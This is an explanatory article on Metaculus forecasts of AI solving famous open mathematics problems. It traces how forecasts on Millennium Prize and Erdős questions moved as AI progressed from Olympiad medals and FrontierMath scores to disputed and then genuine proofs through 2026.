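# Metaculus forecasts of AI solving major open mathematics problems

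## What Metaculus asked about AI and famous mathematical problems

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where anyone can estimate the probability or date of a future event. It began with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Since 2020 its users have forecast whether and when artificial intelligence will solve famous open problems in mathematics, especially the Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were then unsolved. In the autumn of 2026 AI settled two of those six, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, so some of the forecasts can now be compared with what happened. How far the comparison can go depends on the exact wording of the questions, which varies a good deal.

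### How a forecast comes about

Forecasters answer a binary (Yes-or-No) question with a probability of Yes, and a date question by spreading probability over a range of possible dates. Metaculus combines the answers into a community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. On a date question, the median is the date by which the combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates by which that chance is 25% and 75%, so the distance between them measures how unsure the crowd is. Binary questions also have a bracketed range, but it covers the middle half of the individual forecasts and so measures how much forecasters disagree.

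Metaculus forecasters don't stake money but compete for scores, medals and some cash prizes. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives this as the difference between the site and prediction markets such as Polymarket. By the site's own figures, events with a community prediction of 70% happen roughly 70% of the time. That is an average over a great many questions, so it offers little guidance on a single question where a dozen people have forecast an event with one precedent since 2000.

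Metaculus administrators resolve each question by its resolution criteria, the written conditions that Metaculus likens to a legal contract. Besides Yes, No or a date, they can resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear to decide, or annul it when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Nobody receives a score in either case. Mathematics questions leave plenty of room for dispute because whether a proof is complete, who found it and whether a journal has published it are separate matters that can be settled years apart.

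### Millennium problems, Erdős problems and Lean

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* describes them all. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how closely one can estimate the number of primes. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Hodge conjecture concern the geometry of polynomial equations. The Yang–Mills problem is to find a rigorous foundation for a type of quantum theory used in particle physics. The seventh problem, the Poincaré conjecture, concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman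 proved it in preprints from 2002 and 2003, and it was the only one of the seven solved before 2026.

The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, after a long delay. Its rules make some delay unavoidable, because it considers a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept it. A forecaster who takes "solved" to mean that Clay has paid the prize should therefore give a date years later than one who takes it to mean that mathematicians are convinced.

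Erdős problems are a much looser collection. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions in his papers and talks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began gathering them for private use early in 2023, then put a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com, using code written by ChatGPT (Quanta Magazine, 2026). By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The unsolved count is already out of date, because in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 hard Erdős problems that Epoch AI uses as a test. The problems vary enormously in difficulty. Some had attracted hardly any attention and were solved with modest effort, while others are central to whole subfields, so a report that AI has solved "an Erdős problem"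 means little until one knows which.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the statement to be proved is translated correctly into Lean, a proof that passes the check is sound, barring a bug in Lean itself. But writing a proof in Lean takes a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a well-known Erdős problem, which took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could simply cite.

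### The questions

The full text of the resolution criteria has not been found for any of the questions below. The available sources are stored copies of the question pages, which give titles, forecasts and some dates. One copy of question 4923 has a heading for the criteria but no text under it. The titles are therefore the best evidence of the conditions for resolution. Each figure below is the value shown on one stored copy at one date.

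Question 4923, Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, opened on 14 August 2020, with forecasting due to close at the end of 2029 and resolution due by the end of 2034. It had 230 forecasters by November 2025, far more than the other Millennium questions that were still open. On 21 December 2024 Metaculus showed 40%, with the middle half of the forecasts between 20% and 65%. Because the title says "next", only the first of the six remaining problems to be solved counts. If a person solves it, the answer is No, even if AI solves another one later. The title doesn't specify how much human help "by AI" allows, or how the question resolves if all six are still unsolved at the end of 2034.

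Metaculus opened question 17432, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, on 20 June 2023. It would resolve Yes if AI solved any of the six remaining problems before July 2025. In January 2025, the combined forecast from 75 forecasters was 0.8%. The question had 87 forecasters by the end and resolved No.

Question 28536, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), has the strictest conditions. It opened on 1 October 2024. An AI system working independently must solve a Millennium problem or show it to be undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A peer-reviewed mathematics journal must then publish the result. Eighteen people had forecast by August 2025, with a median of August 2035 and an upper quartile of October 2044. The lower quartile was given only as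 "before 1 January 2030", because the scale begins on that day. Forecasters could give earlier dates only a single combined probability, 26.8% in this reading, so nobody can tell how much of it they gave to 2026.

Metaculus question 236, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, does not mention AI. Metaculus question numbers increase over time, so it must be years older than the others. A copy of the page from January 2025 shows a forecast of 58% from 182 forecasters, with forecasting already closed. The closing date is blank on that copy and no other record of it has been found, so the age of the forecast is unknown.

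Two date questions also allow a solution by either a human or an AI. One is about when the next Millennium problem will be solved, and the other is about when each of the remaining six will be. In November 2025, the first had 61 forecasters and the second had 21. Their opening dates are missing from the record. Fewer than 21 people may have given a date for any one problem, such as the Hodge conjecture, because Metaculus does not require forecasters to answer every part of a grouped question.

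Metaculus question 4880, *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, is about the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most selective journals in the field. Its number suggests that it opened shortly before question 4923, in 2020. In January 2025 it had 29 forecasters and a median forecast of May 2030, with quartiles of July 2025 and February 2037. Because the condition is authorship, an AI system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without resolving the question if the mathematicians who write up the proof list only themselves as authors. A program could also, in principle, be listed as an author for something much smaller.

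Metaculus also asked a few questions about single problems and proof-checking. In *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters in December 2024 gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of being true, assuming someone settles it by 2100. *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) concerns a famous problem outside the Clay list, whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The median forecast from 26 forecasters was 2047, and the upper quartile was 2105. In *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, 127 forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI will be able to turn any published proof into a checkable form before 2030.

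Metaculus' 2021 essay *Riemann Hypothesis* shows how forecasters reasoned before they included AI in their calculations. The community median for settling the hypothesis was then 2067. The essay also gives two estimates based on Laplace's rule, which says that an event that has happened s times in n trials has a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next trial. Seven Millennium problems over 21 years make 147 trials with one success, the Poincaré conjecture, so the chance per problem per year is 2/149, or about 1.34%. At that constant rate, the average wait is 74.5 years and the median wait is 74.5 × ln 2, about 52 years, which gives 2073. The other estimate starts from the 162 years since Riemann posed the problem. If the effort spent on it had grown by 2% a year, the total by 2021 would equal about 50 years of work at the 2021 level, and the median would be 2021 + 50 × ln 2, or 2056.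 Neither formula accounts for a sudden change in how the work is done, such as AI taking on part of it.

### Three forecasts from November 2024

A single stored page of question 17432 shows three other forecasts from mid-November 2024. Metaculus then expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in October 2031 and an independent, peer-reviewed AI solution to arrive in October 2039, and it gave AI a 40% chance of solving the next problem. At first sight, the 2039 date seems to contradict the 40% chance, because the next problem was expected to be solved eight years earlier.

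The three can all hold, because they are about different events. Take some ways the future could have gone from there:

| What happens | Date of next solution | Question 4923 | Question 28536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician solves one problem in 2031; AI alone solves another, published in 2039 | 2031 | No | 2039 |
| AI alone solves one in 2031; a journal publishes the proof in 2033 | 2031 | Yes | 2033 |
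| A mathematician and an AI system solve one together in 2031 | 2031 | Depends on the missing criteria | Still open |

The first row matches both median dates exactly, and forecasters gave its "No" a 60% probability. The third row is awkward because much mathematics with AI is joint work, and a joint proof could count as a solution "by AI" under question 4923 but fail the "operating independently" condition in question 28536.

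The numbers also limit one another. A median of October 2039 is an even chance that AI will have met the strict condition by then, yet AI had only a 40% chance of taking the next problem. If an independent AI solution always counts as one "by AI", the other ten points at least must come from futures like the first row, where people get there first and AI follows with a different problem. (If question 4923 were to resolve No for want of any solution by 2034, part of the ten points could instead be AI taking the next problem a little too late.)

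The forecast on question 236 is inconsistent with the one on the date question. A 58% chance of a solution before 2028 implies a median date before 2028, but the median on the date question was October 2031. The most likely explanation is that forecasting on question 236 had stopped, so users could no longer lower their figure as years passed without a solution. Laplace's rule gives a result closer to the later date. With 24 years elapsed by 2024, it gives each problem a 2/170 chance of being solved per year and the six together about 7%, which puts the median date for the next solution at about 2034. October 2031 is a few years earlier, so the crowd was somewhat more optimistic than the historical rate alone would justify.

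### How much weight the readings can bear

The median forecast on Metaculus question 28536 shifts easily because few people have forecast on it. In January 2025 the median was March 2034, more than five years earlier than in November. Another copy from early 2025 shows a median of December 2033 with 14 forecasters, and by July the median had moved later again, to July 2036, with 16. Two or three people changing their minds, or joining with strong views, could account for much of that movement, so a shift of a year or two on this question is not evidence that informed opinion had changed. By comparison, 281 people forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

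A web archive can store an old version of a page under a new date. The page behind the November 2024 comparison was stored in 2025, but its news items are from 12 and 13 November 2024. An undated copy of question 28536 shows 10 forecasters and a median of January 2037. It probably dates from around 21 December 2024, because it has fewer forecasters than the 14 of early 2025 and carries the same survey notice as the copy of question 4923 from that day.

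Several searches found no Metaculus question about Erdős problems, although they were among the first open problems that AI solved.

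## From AlphaProof to Olympiad gold, July 2024 to summer 2025

Between July 2024 and July 2025, AI systems went from silver to gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. None of these results involved solving an open problem, but they gave Metaculus forecasters new evidence about how soon AI might solve one. The surviving records of the forecasts show roughly whether they moved in response.

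### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Olympiad contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. Human graders give each written proof up to seven points. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

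AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then searched for a series of steps that the Lean checker would accept. It had learned to search by attempting millions of practice problems and training on every proof that passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the one geometry problem, using a formal language that Google devised for the purpose. AlphaProof had several days to work, far longer than the contestants had.

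AlphaProof's most striking success was problem 6, which hardly any contestant solved. The problem concerns a function with a given property. A human solver would prove a series of general facts about the function, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly to get a long, tedious proof by cases. The proof is valid, but Epoch AI was not much impressed and thought most mathematicians would see the method as a dead end for interesting problems. AlphaProof also failed on both combinatorics problems, which require less background knowledge and more invention. On this evidence, AI could produce long, fully checked proofs, but it showed little sign of the new ideas that mathematicians expected a Millennium problem to need.

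The surviving Metaculus readings don't show whether the AlphaProof news changed forecasts. Question 28536, on an independent AI solution to a Millennium problem, opened about two months later. Question 4923, on whether AI will solve the next one, had been open since 2020, but its earliest surviving reading is the 40% that Metaculus showed in November 2024.

### FrontierMath and o3

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest take days. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, and the AI model submits a short program that returns it, so grading is automatic. But nobody checks a proof, so a model can score by spotting the right pattern without being able to show why it holds. An open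 problem has no known answer to check against, and solving it requires a proof.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%. Earlier that month, Metaculus had opened question 30751, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). By February 2025 the median forecast was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%.

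The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The forecast was much too high, and even its lower quartile was above the result. Only 15 people had contributed to it, and they may have extrapolated from o3's sudden jump. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, put the same question to 421 people and got a median of 40%, almost exactly right. A later, undated copy of the Metaculus page shows 42.4% from 22 forecasters, so the crowd did correct itself, though perhaps only when the year was nearly over.

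Errors in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the original problems. If every error had prevented a correct answer from scoring, no system could have scored more than 58% in 2025. Some errors were probably less damaging, but the median forecast of 65.7% may still have been impossible to achieve, so the miss is weak evidence that forecasters overrated AI.

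Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the original benchmark. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers and 88% on the harder Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the corrections generally raised scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The newest top result in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* is 100%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, in a test that Epoch AI began on 29 September 2026.

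OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and many of the solutions, which is an obvious reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI, and it compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on those with the model's scores on the rest. The model did worse on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 (42% versus 52%) but better on those in Tier 4 (55% versus 25%), and neither difference was statistically significant.

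In 2025, it was unclear how well a high benchmark score predicted success on open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new mathematical insight. The gap turned out to be short. The best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026, the month AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

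### Gold in July 2025

At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

The OpenAI and Google systems differed from AlphaProof more in method than in score. Both were language models that read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose, without Lean or a human translator. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI as saying that its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said that it had used general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the Olympiad. Google announced its result two days after OpenAI, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially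 achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) presents the score as official.

In forecasts that Epoch AI published shortly before the contest, an analyst gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result for it, and put the chance that some language model would solve three problems at 60%. Language models had seemed weak at proofs because much of their training in mathematics used problems with short answers that a computer could mark. The analyst saw only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a really creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3.

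Even so, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medals revealed little new ability. Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from a similar American contest in May, and the problem that neither model solved in July was the "brutal" one. That seems a fair judgement on creativity, but it understates the change in method, since a general model that can write a rigorous proof in prose can at least attempt any problem that can be stated in words. However, an Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, while an open problem may need years of work and the statement to be proved may be false.

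### Why gold did not settle the gold-medal question

Question 6728 is about when an open-source AI will win IMO gold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold with closed models, so neither result counted. In October 2024 the median forecast was July 2026, with quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. On 4 July 2025, shortly before the contest, it was 21 June 2026, according to a list of related forecasts in Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). By August, with 296 forecasters, it was 15 August 2026, nearly two months later than before the contest.

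That is reasonable because the Olympiad takes place once a year, and when the 2025 contest passed without an open-source winner, the next chance was in July 2026. The effect is clearer in a similar Metaculus question without the open-source condition, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* Its median was 10 January 2026 just before the contest and 24 July 2026 in November.

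Many of the forecasts on question 6728 also seem to have been out of date. In November 2025 the lower quartile of the forecast was 15 July 2025, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected Metaculus to backdate the result, but more likely they had not returned to the page. Removing that quarter and rescaling the rest would put the median around mid-2027.

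The record of question 6728 stops there, with the question still open, and no resolution has turned up. Two later results could have settled it:

- On 27 November 2025, Willison (2025) reported the release of DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that anyone can download under an open licence. It had reached gold level on the 2025 problems.
- Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test on the 2026 problems, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, another downloadable model, scored 30 points. The gold threshold was 29. Cline, which makes a coding tool, had the proofs graded blind.

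Which one counts depends on the resolution criteria, part of which survives in an online discussion of a bet on the same event. That part requires the AI to reach gold level on the most recent Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2 meets this condition, because the 2025 contest was still the latest in November. But the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier competition for AI systems mentioned in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, required developers to release their system before the contest. Under a rule like that, DeepSeekMath-V2 came four months too late. Metaculus might also refuse to call a model open-source if its developer has released the trained model but not the training data. The August forecast was about nine months too late if the answer is November 2025, and almost exactly right if it is the summer of 2026.

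*When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022) is a related Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier than the median forecast of 28 November 2025.

### Whether the Millennium forecasts followed events

Question 17432 is the simplest case, with a July 2025 deadline for an AI solution. In November 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 1% among 73 forecasters, and the mean was 2.8% because a few people gave much higher probabilities. The historical rate supports a forecast near 1%: if the six problems together have a 7% chance of a solution per year, half a year gives 3.5%, and a 40% share for AI makes that 1.4%. The deadline passed without a solution, but that outcome can't show whether 1% was a better forecast than 0.1% or 5%, since it is consistent with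 all three. AI solved its first Millennium problem 14 months after the deadline.

Question 28536 has the most readings, and its median moved by years at a time.

| Date of reading | Median | Upper quartile | Chance before 2030 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2024 | October 2039 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| About 21 December 2024 | January 2037 | Not shown | Not shown | 10 |
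| January 2025 | December 2033 | June 2046 | 39.3% | 14 |
| 4 July 2025 | July 2036 | September 2047 | 27.8% | 16 |
| July or August 2025 | December 2035 | August 2045 | 26.5% | 17 |
| 11 August 2025 | August 2035 | October 2044 | 26.8% | 18 |

The median fell by almost six years around the time of o3, and by another 11 months after the Olympiad. The fall around o3 may be at least partly a real reaction to the model, but nearly half of it had happened by about 21 December, the day after OpenAI announced o3, and the number of forecasters then grew from 10 to 14.

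Between January and July 2025, the median moved two and a half years later, although AI was getting better at mathematics throughout. The chance of a solution before 2030 fell from the 39.3% that Metaculus showed in January to 27.8%. Two new forecasters had joined the original 14, but if every forecast had equal weight, they could not have caused this drop alone. Even two forecasts of 0% would have lowered the average only to about 34%. Some of the original 14 must also have changed their minds, or their forecasts must have lost weight as they aged.

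The median's move to an earlier date after the Olympiad looks even less like a response to the medals. The chance of a solution before 2030 went down by a point, from 27.8% on Metaculus's July page to 26.8% on its August page. It should have gone up if the medals had persuaded forecasters that AI was close to solving a Millennium problem. The median became earlier only because forecasters moved some probability from the distant future to the 2030s.

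A single new forecaster could have caused most of that change. On the July page, 22 percentage points of probability are spread over the six and a half years from 2030 to the median, or about 3.4 points a year. If every forecast had equal weight, one new forecaster among 17 who was certain of an early date would add about three points before the old median and make the median roughly ten months earlier. This is only a rough guide because Metaculus combines forecasts in a more complicated way, but two people did join between the July and August readings.

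Metaculus forecasts with more participants barely changed. The forecast on question 4923 was 40% in December 2024, from 223 people, and 38% in November 2025, from 230. Over about the same period, the median date for the next solution to a Millennium problem, by a human or an AI, moved from October 2031 to September 2031. This suggests that o3 and the Olympiad medals did not change many forecasters' minds about the Millennium problems.

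## The disputed Erdős claims of late 2025 and the proofs that followed

In the autumn of 2025, news about AI and mathematics shifted from contests and benchmarks to open problems. In October, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but they withdrew the claim within days because all ten already had published solutions. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved one of the best-known Erdős conjectures. Between these two events, in November 2025, come the last surviving Metaculus readings on AI and the Millennium problems.

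### Ten solutions that already existed

One evening in October, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 on erdosproblems.com looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had taken leave to work at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for a solution to every problem listed as open.

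Sawhney and Sellke describe the results in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems and partial results on ten others. The two mathematicians also corrected a misprint in one problem. They solved another, problem 848, by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions that three people had posted on the website.

Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and claimed partial results for 11 more. Although "found solutions" could describe a literature search, "previously unsolved" implied that the solutions were new. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (*OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem*, 2026). According to The Decoder, a technology news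 site, Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted the mistake.

Some critics erred in the opposite direction and understated what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet", but it also had to work out that the texts it found answered Erdős's questions. The paper that solves problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side remark in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The ability to find such solutions is still weak evidence about whether AI can solve the Millennium problems, since the Riemann hypothesis, for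 example, has no published proof to find.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* about using the model in his research. He found that it saved him time, but thought AI was not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

### Problem 124

The next dispute was about the problem rather than the proof. At the end of November 2025, the AI start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 by itself and written the proof in Lean. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

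Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked users of a Lean discussion forum whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to check that the Lean statement matched what Erdős meant and that nobody had already published a solution. Bloom then wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof seemed to have no bearing on it. The easier one is in two little-known problem collections from 1997, where Erdős may have miswritten the question. Bloom thought the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before.

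Lean could not have prevented this dispute, because a person has to judge whether the statement being proved is the interesting one.

### What "solved" can mean

Misstated problems turned out to be very common. In the first days of December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the full count, failures included. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could settle 200 of them, finding 137 wrong and 63 correct. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made the problem trivial. The other 13 were meaningful, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

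With the two earlier disputes, the study gives an example of each main kind of "solved":

- A solution from the literature. GPT-5 located the forgotten answer to problem 1043.
- A misstated problem solved on a technicality. Aristotle proved the easy version of problem 124.
- A new proof close to known work. Aletheia was the first to solve problem 652, as far as anyone knows, but the answer follows at once from published results.
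- A new proof. Aletheia also solved problem 1051, by an argument that Feng and colleagues could not trace to any earlier one. They described the problem as "slightly non-trivial", and mathematicians working with AI later extended the solution into a research paper.

New proofs can be hard to tell from old ones. Aletheia rediscovered three of the published solutions without looking them up, and it may have absorbed them indirectly in training. Two researchers thought an elegant proof from GPT-5 about error-correcting codes was new, until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same argument almost three years earlier. In the Aletheia study, checking the literature took longer than checking the proofs. The literature check reduced the number of new solutions from nine to five, three of which answered only part of a problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*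 (2026), a survey from November, puts the number of new solutions at four.

### From problem 728 to the unit distance conjecture

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

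By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved autonomously by AI. That status was briefly in doubt, because the problem's original statement was vague and some people thought the proof was based on a human observation. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, vouched that it was not. Barreto stressed that the argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, so problem 728 belongs with the new proofs that are close to known work.

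Tao also warned against reading too much into such successes. Tao (2026) wrote on 17 January that people who try AI on an open problem and fail have little reason to report it, while successes spread on social media. He pointed to a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful attempts. According to the database, the true success rate was "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that would still be about six to twelve solutions, but Tao noted that they were overwhelmingly at the easy end and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach.

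The next success was harder to dismiss. In April 2026 Price gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The Erdős sum of such a set is the total of 1/(a log a) over every number a in it. Erdős conjectured that the upper limit on this sum tends to 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a related conjecture in 2022 but got stuck on this one. Tao told Scientific American for *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on it had begun with the same standard moves. GPT-5.4 Pro instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but new to this problem. Its write-up was poor, and experts had to extract the idea.

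On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to construct sets of points with more pairs than this bound allows. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. Gowers, who six months earlier had not expected AI to supply the main idea for a difficult problem, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the Annals of Mathematics "without any hesitation". Bloom, who had objected to the October claim, also supported this one. He and three other mathematicians then used related techniques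 to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

This was hard to predict from success rates. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine. The samples and methods differ, but that is not far above the rate that Tao had cited in January. AI was still failing on almost every problem, even though its best result had gone from a minor divisibility question to a famous conjecture. A forecast about the Millennium problems depends on the best result, which is hard to infer from the average. Forecasters also had little evidence of what the AI companies could do, because until May most of the new results came from hobbyists and students using publicly available models.

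### Epoch AI's 68 hard problems

Because Erdős problems vary so much, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult ones still open in August 2026. He chose 68, each of which had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. By his rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard before then. To solve one, a model must write a complete Lean proof or disproof within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

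OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first test, published on 1 September, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The public usually doesn't hear about failed attempts, but Epoch AI also reports that all 172 attempts on the other problems failed.

Eight weeks later, by 29 October, the number solved had risen sharply to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, for which OpenAI reported 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. These were major open problems from most areas of mathematics,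 so even 6% is a much stronger result than January's 1–2%.

### Why the Metaculus forecasts stood still

In the year to 23 November 2025, the Metaculus forecast on question 4923, whether AI will solve the next Millennium problem, fell only from 40% to 38%. Question 28536 asks about an independent and peer-reviewed AI solution, and by then its median was June 2035, with an upper quartile of March 2044. The median was two months earlier than in August, but the change means little because only 20 people had forecast, two more than before.

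Of the events above, only the October claim came before these readings, and forecasters were right not to react to it. The claim concerned a literature search, which is no reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts were hardly more excited than the forecasters. As late as February 2026, Scientific American wrote that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". A forecaster who followed the subject closely could have seen no reason in November to change the 38% forecast.

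But probably few forecasters were paying attention. Only seven people joined question 4923 between Metaculus's December 2024 and November 2025 readings. The forecast had also barely moved after o3 and the Olympiad medals, which were real advances, so inattention is the more likely reason it didn't respond to weaker evidence either. The readings don't show, however, how many of the 230 forecasters had returned to update their forecasts.

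The proofs of 2026 would have been a better test, but no forecast from either question after November 2025 has been found. The nearest substitute is a narrower Metaculus question, *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, which concerns a separate Epoch AI list of unsolved problems. Its 118 forecasters gave a 29.3% chance that the list would show two AI solutions on 1 May 2026 and an 8.1% chance that it would show more. That left about 63% for one or none, so their caution was correct on that date, less than three weeks before the unit distance announcement.

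Forecasts have moved more on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Since August 2025 its users have traded on *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list that includes three Millennium problems: the Riemann hypothesis, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Hodge conjecture. A proof counts only if AI does more than 90% of the work and most mathematicians accept the result.

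| Date of reading | Before 2026 | Before 2027 | Before 2031 | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
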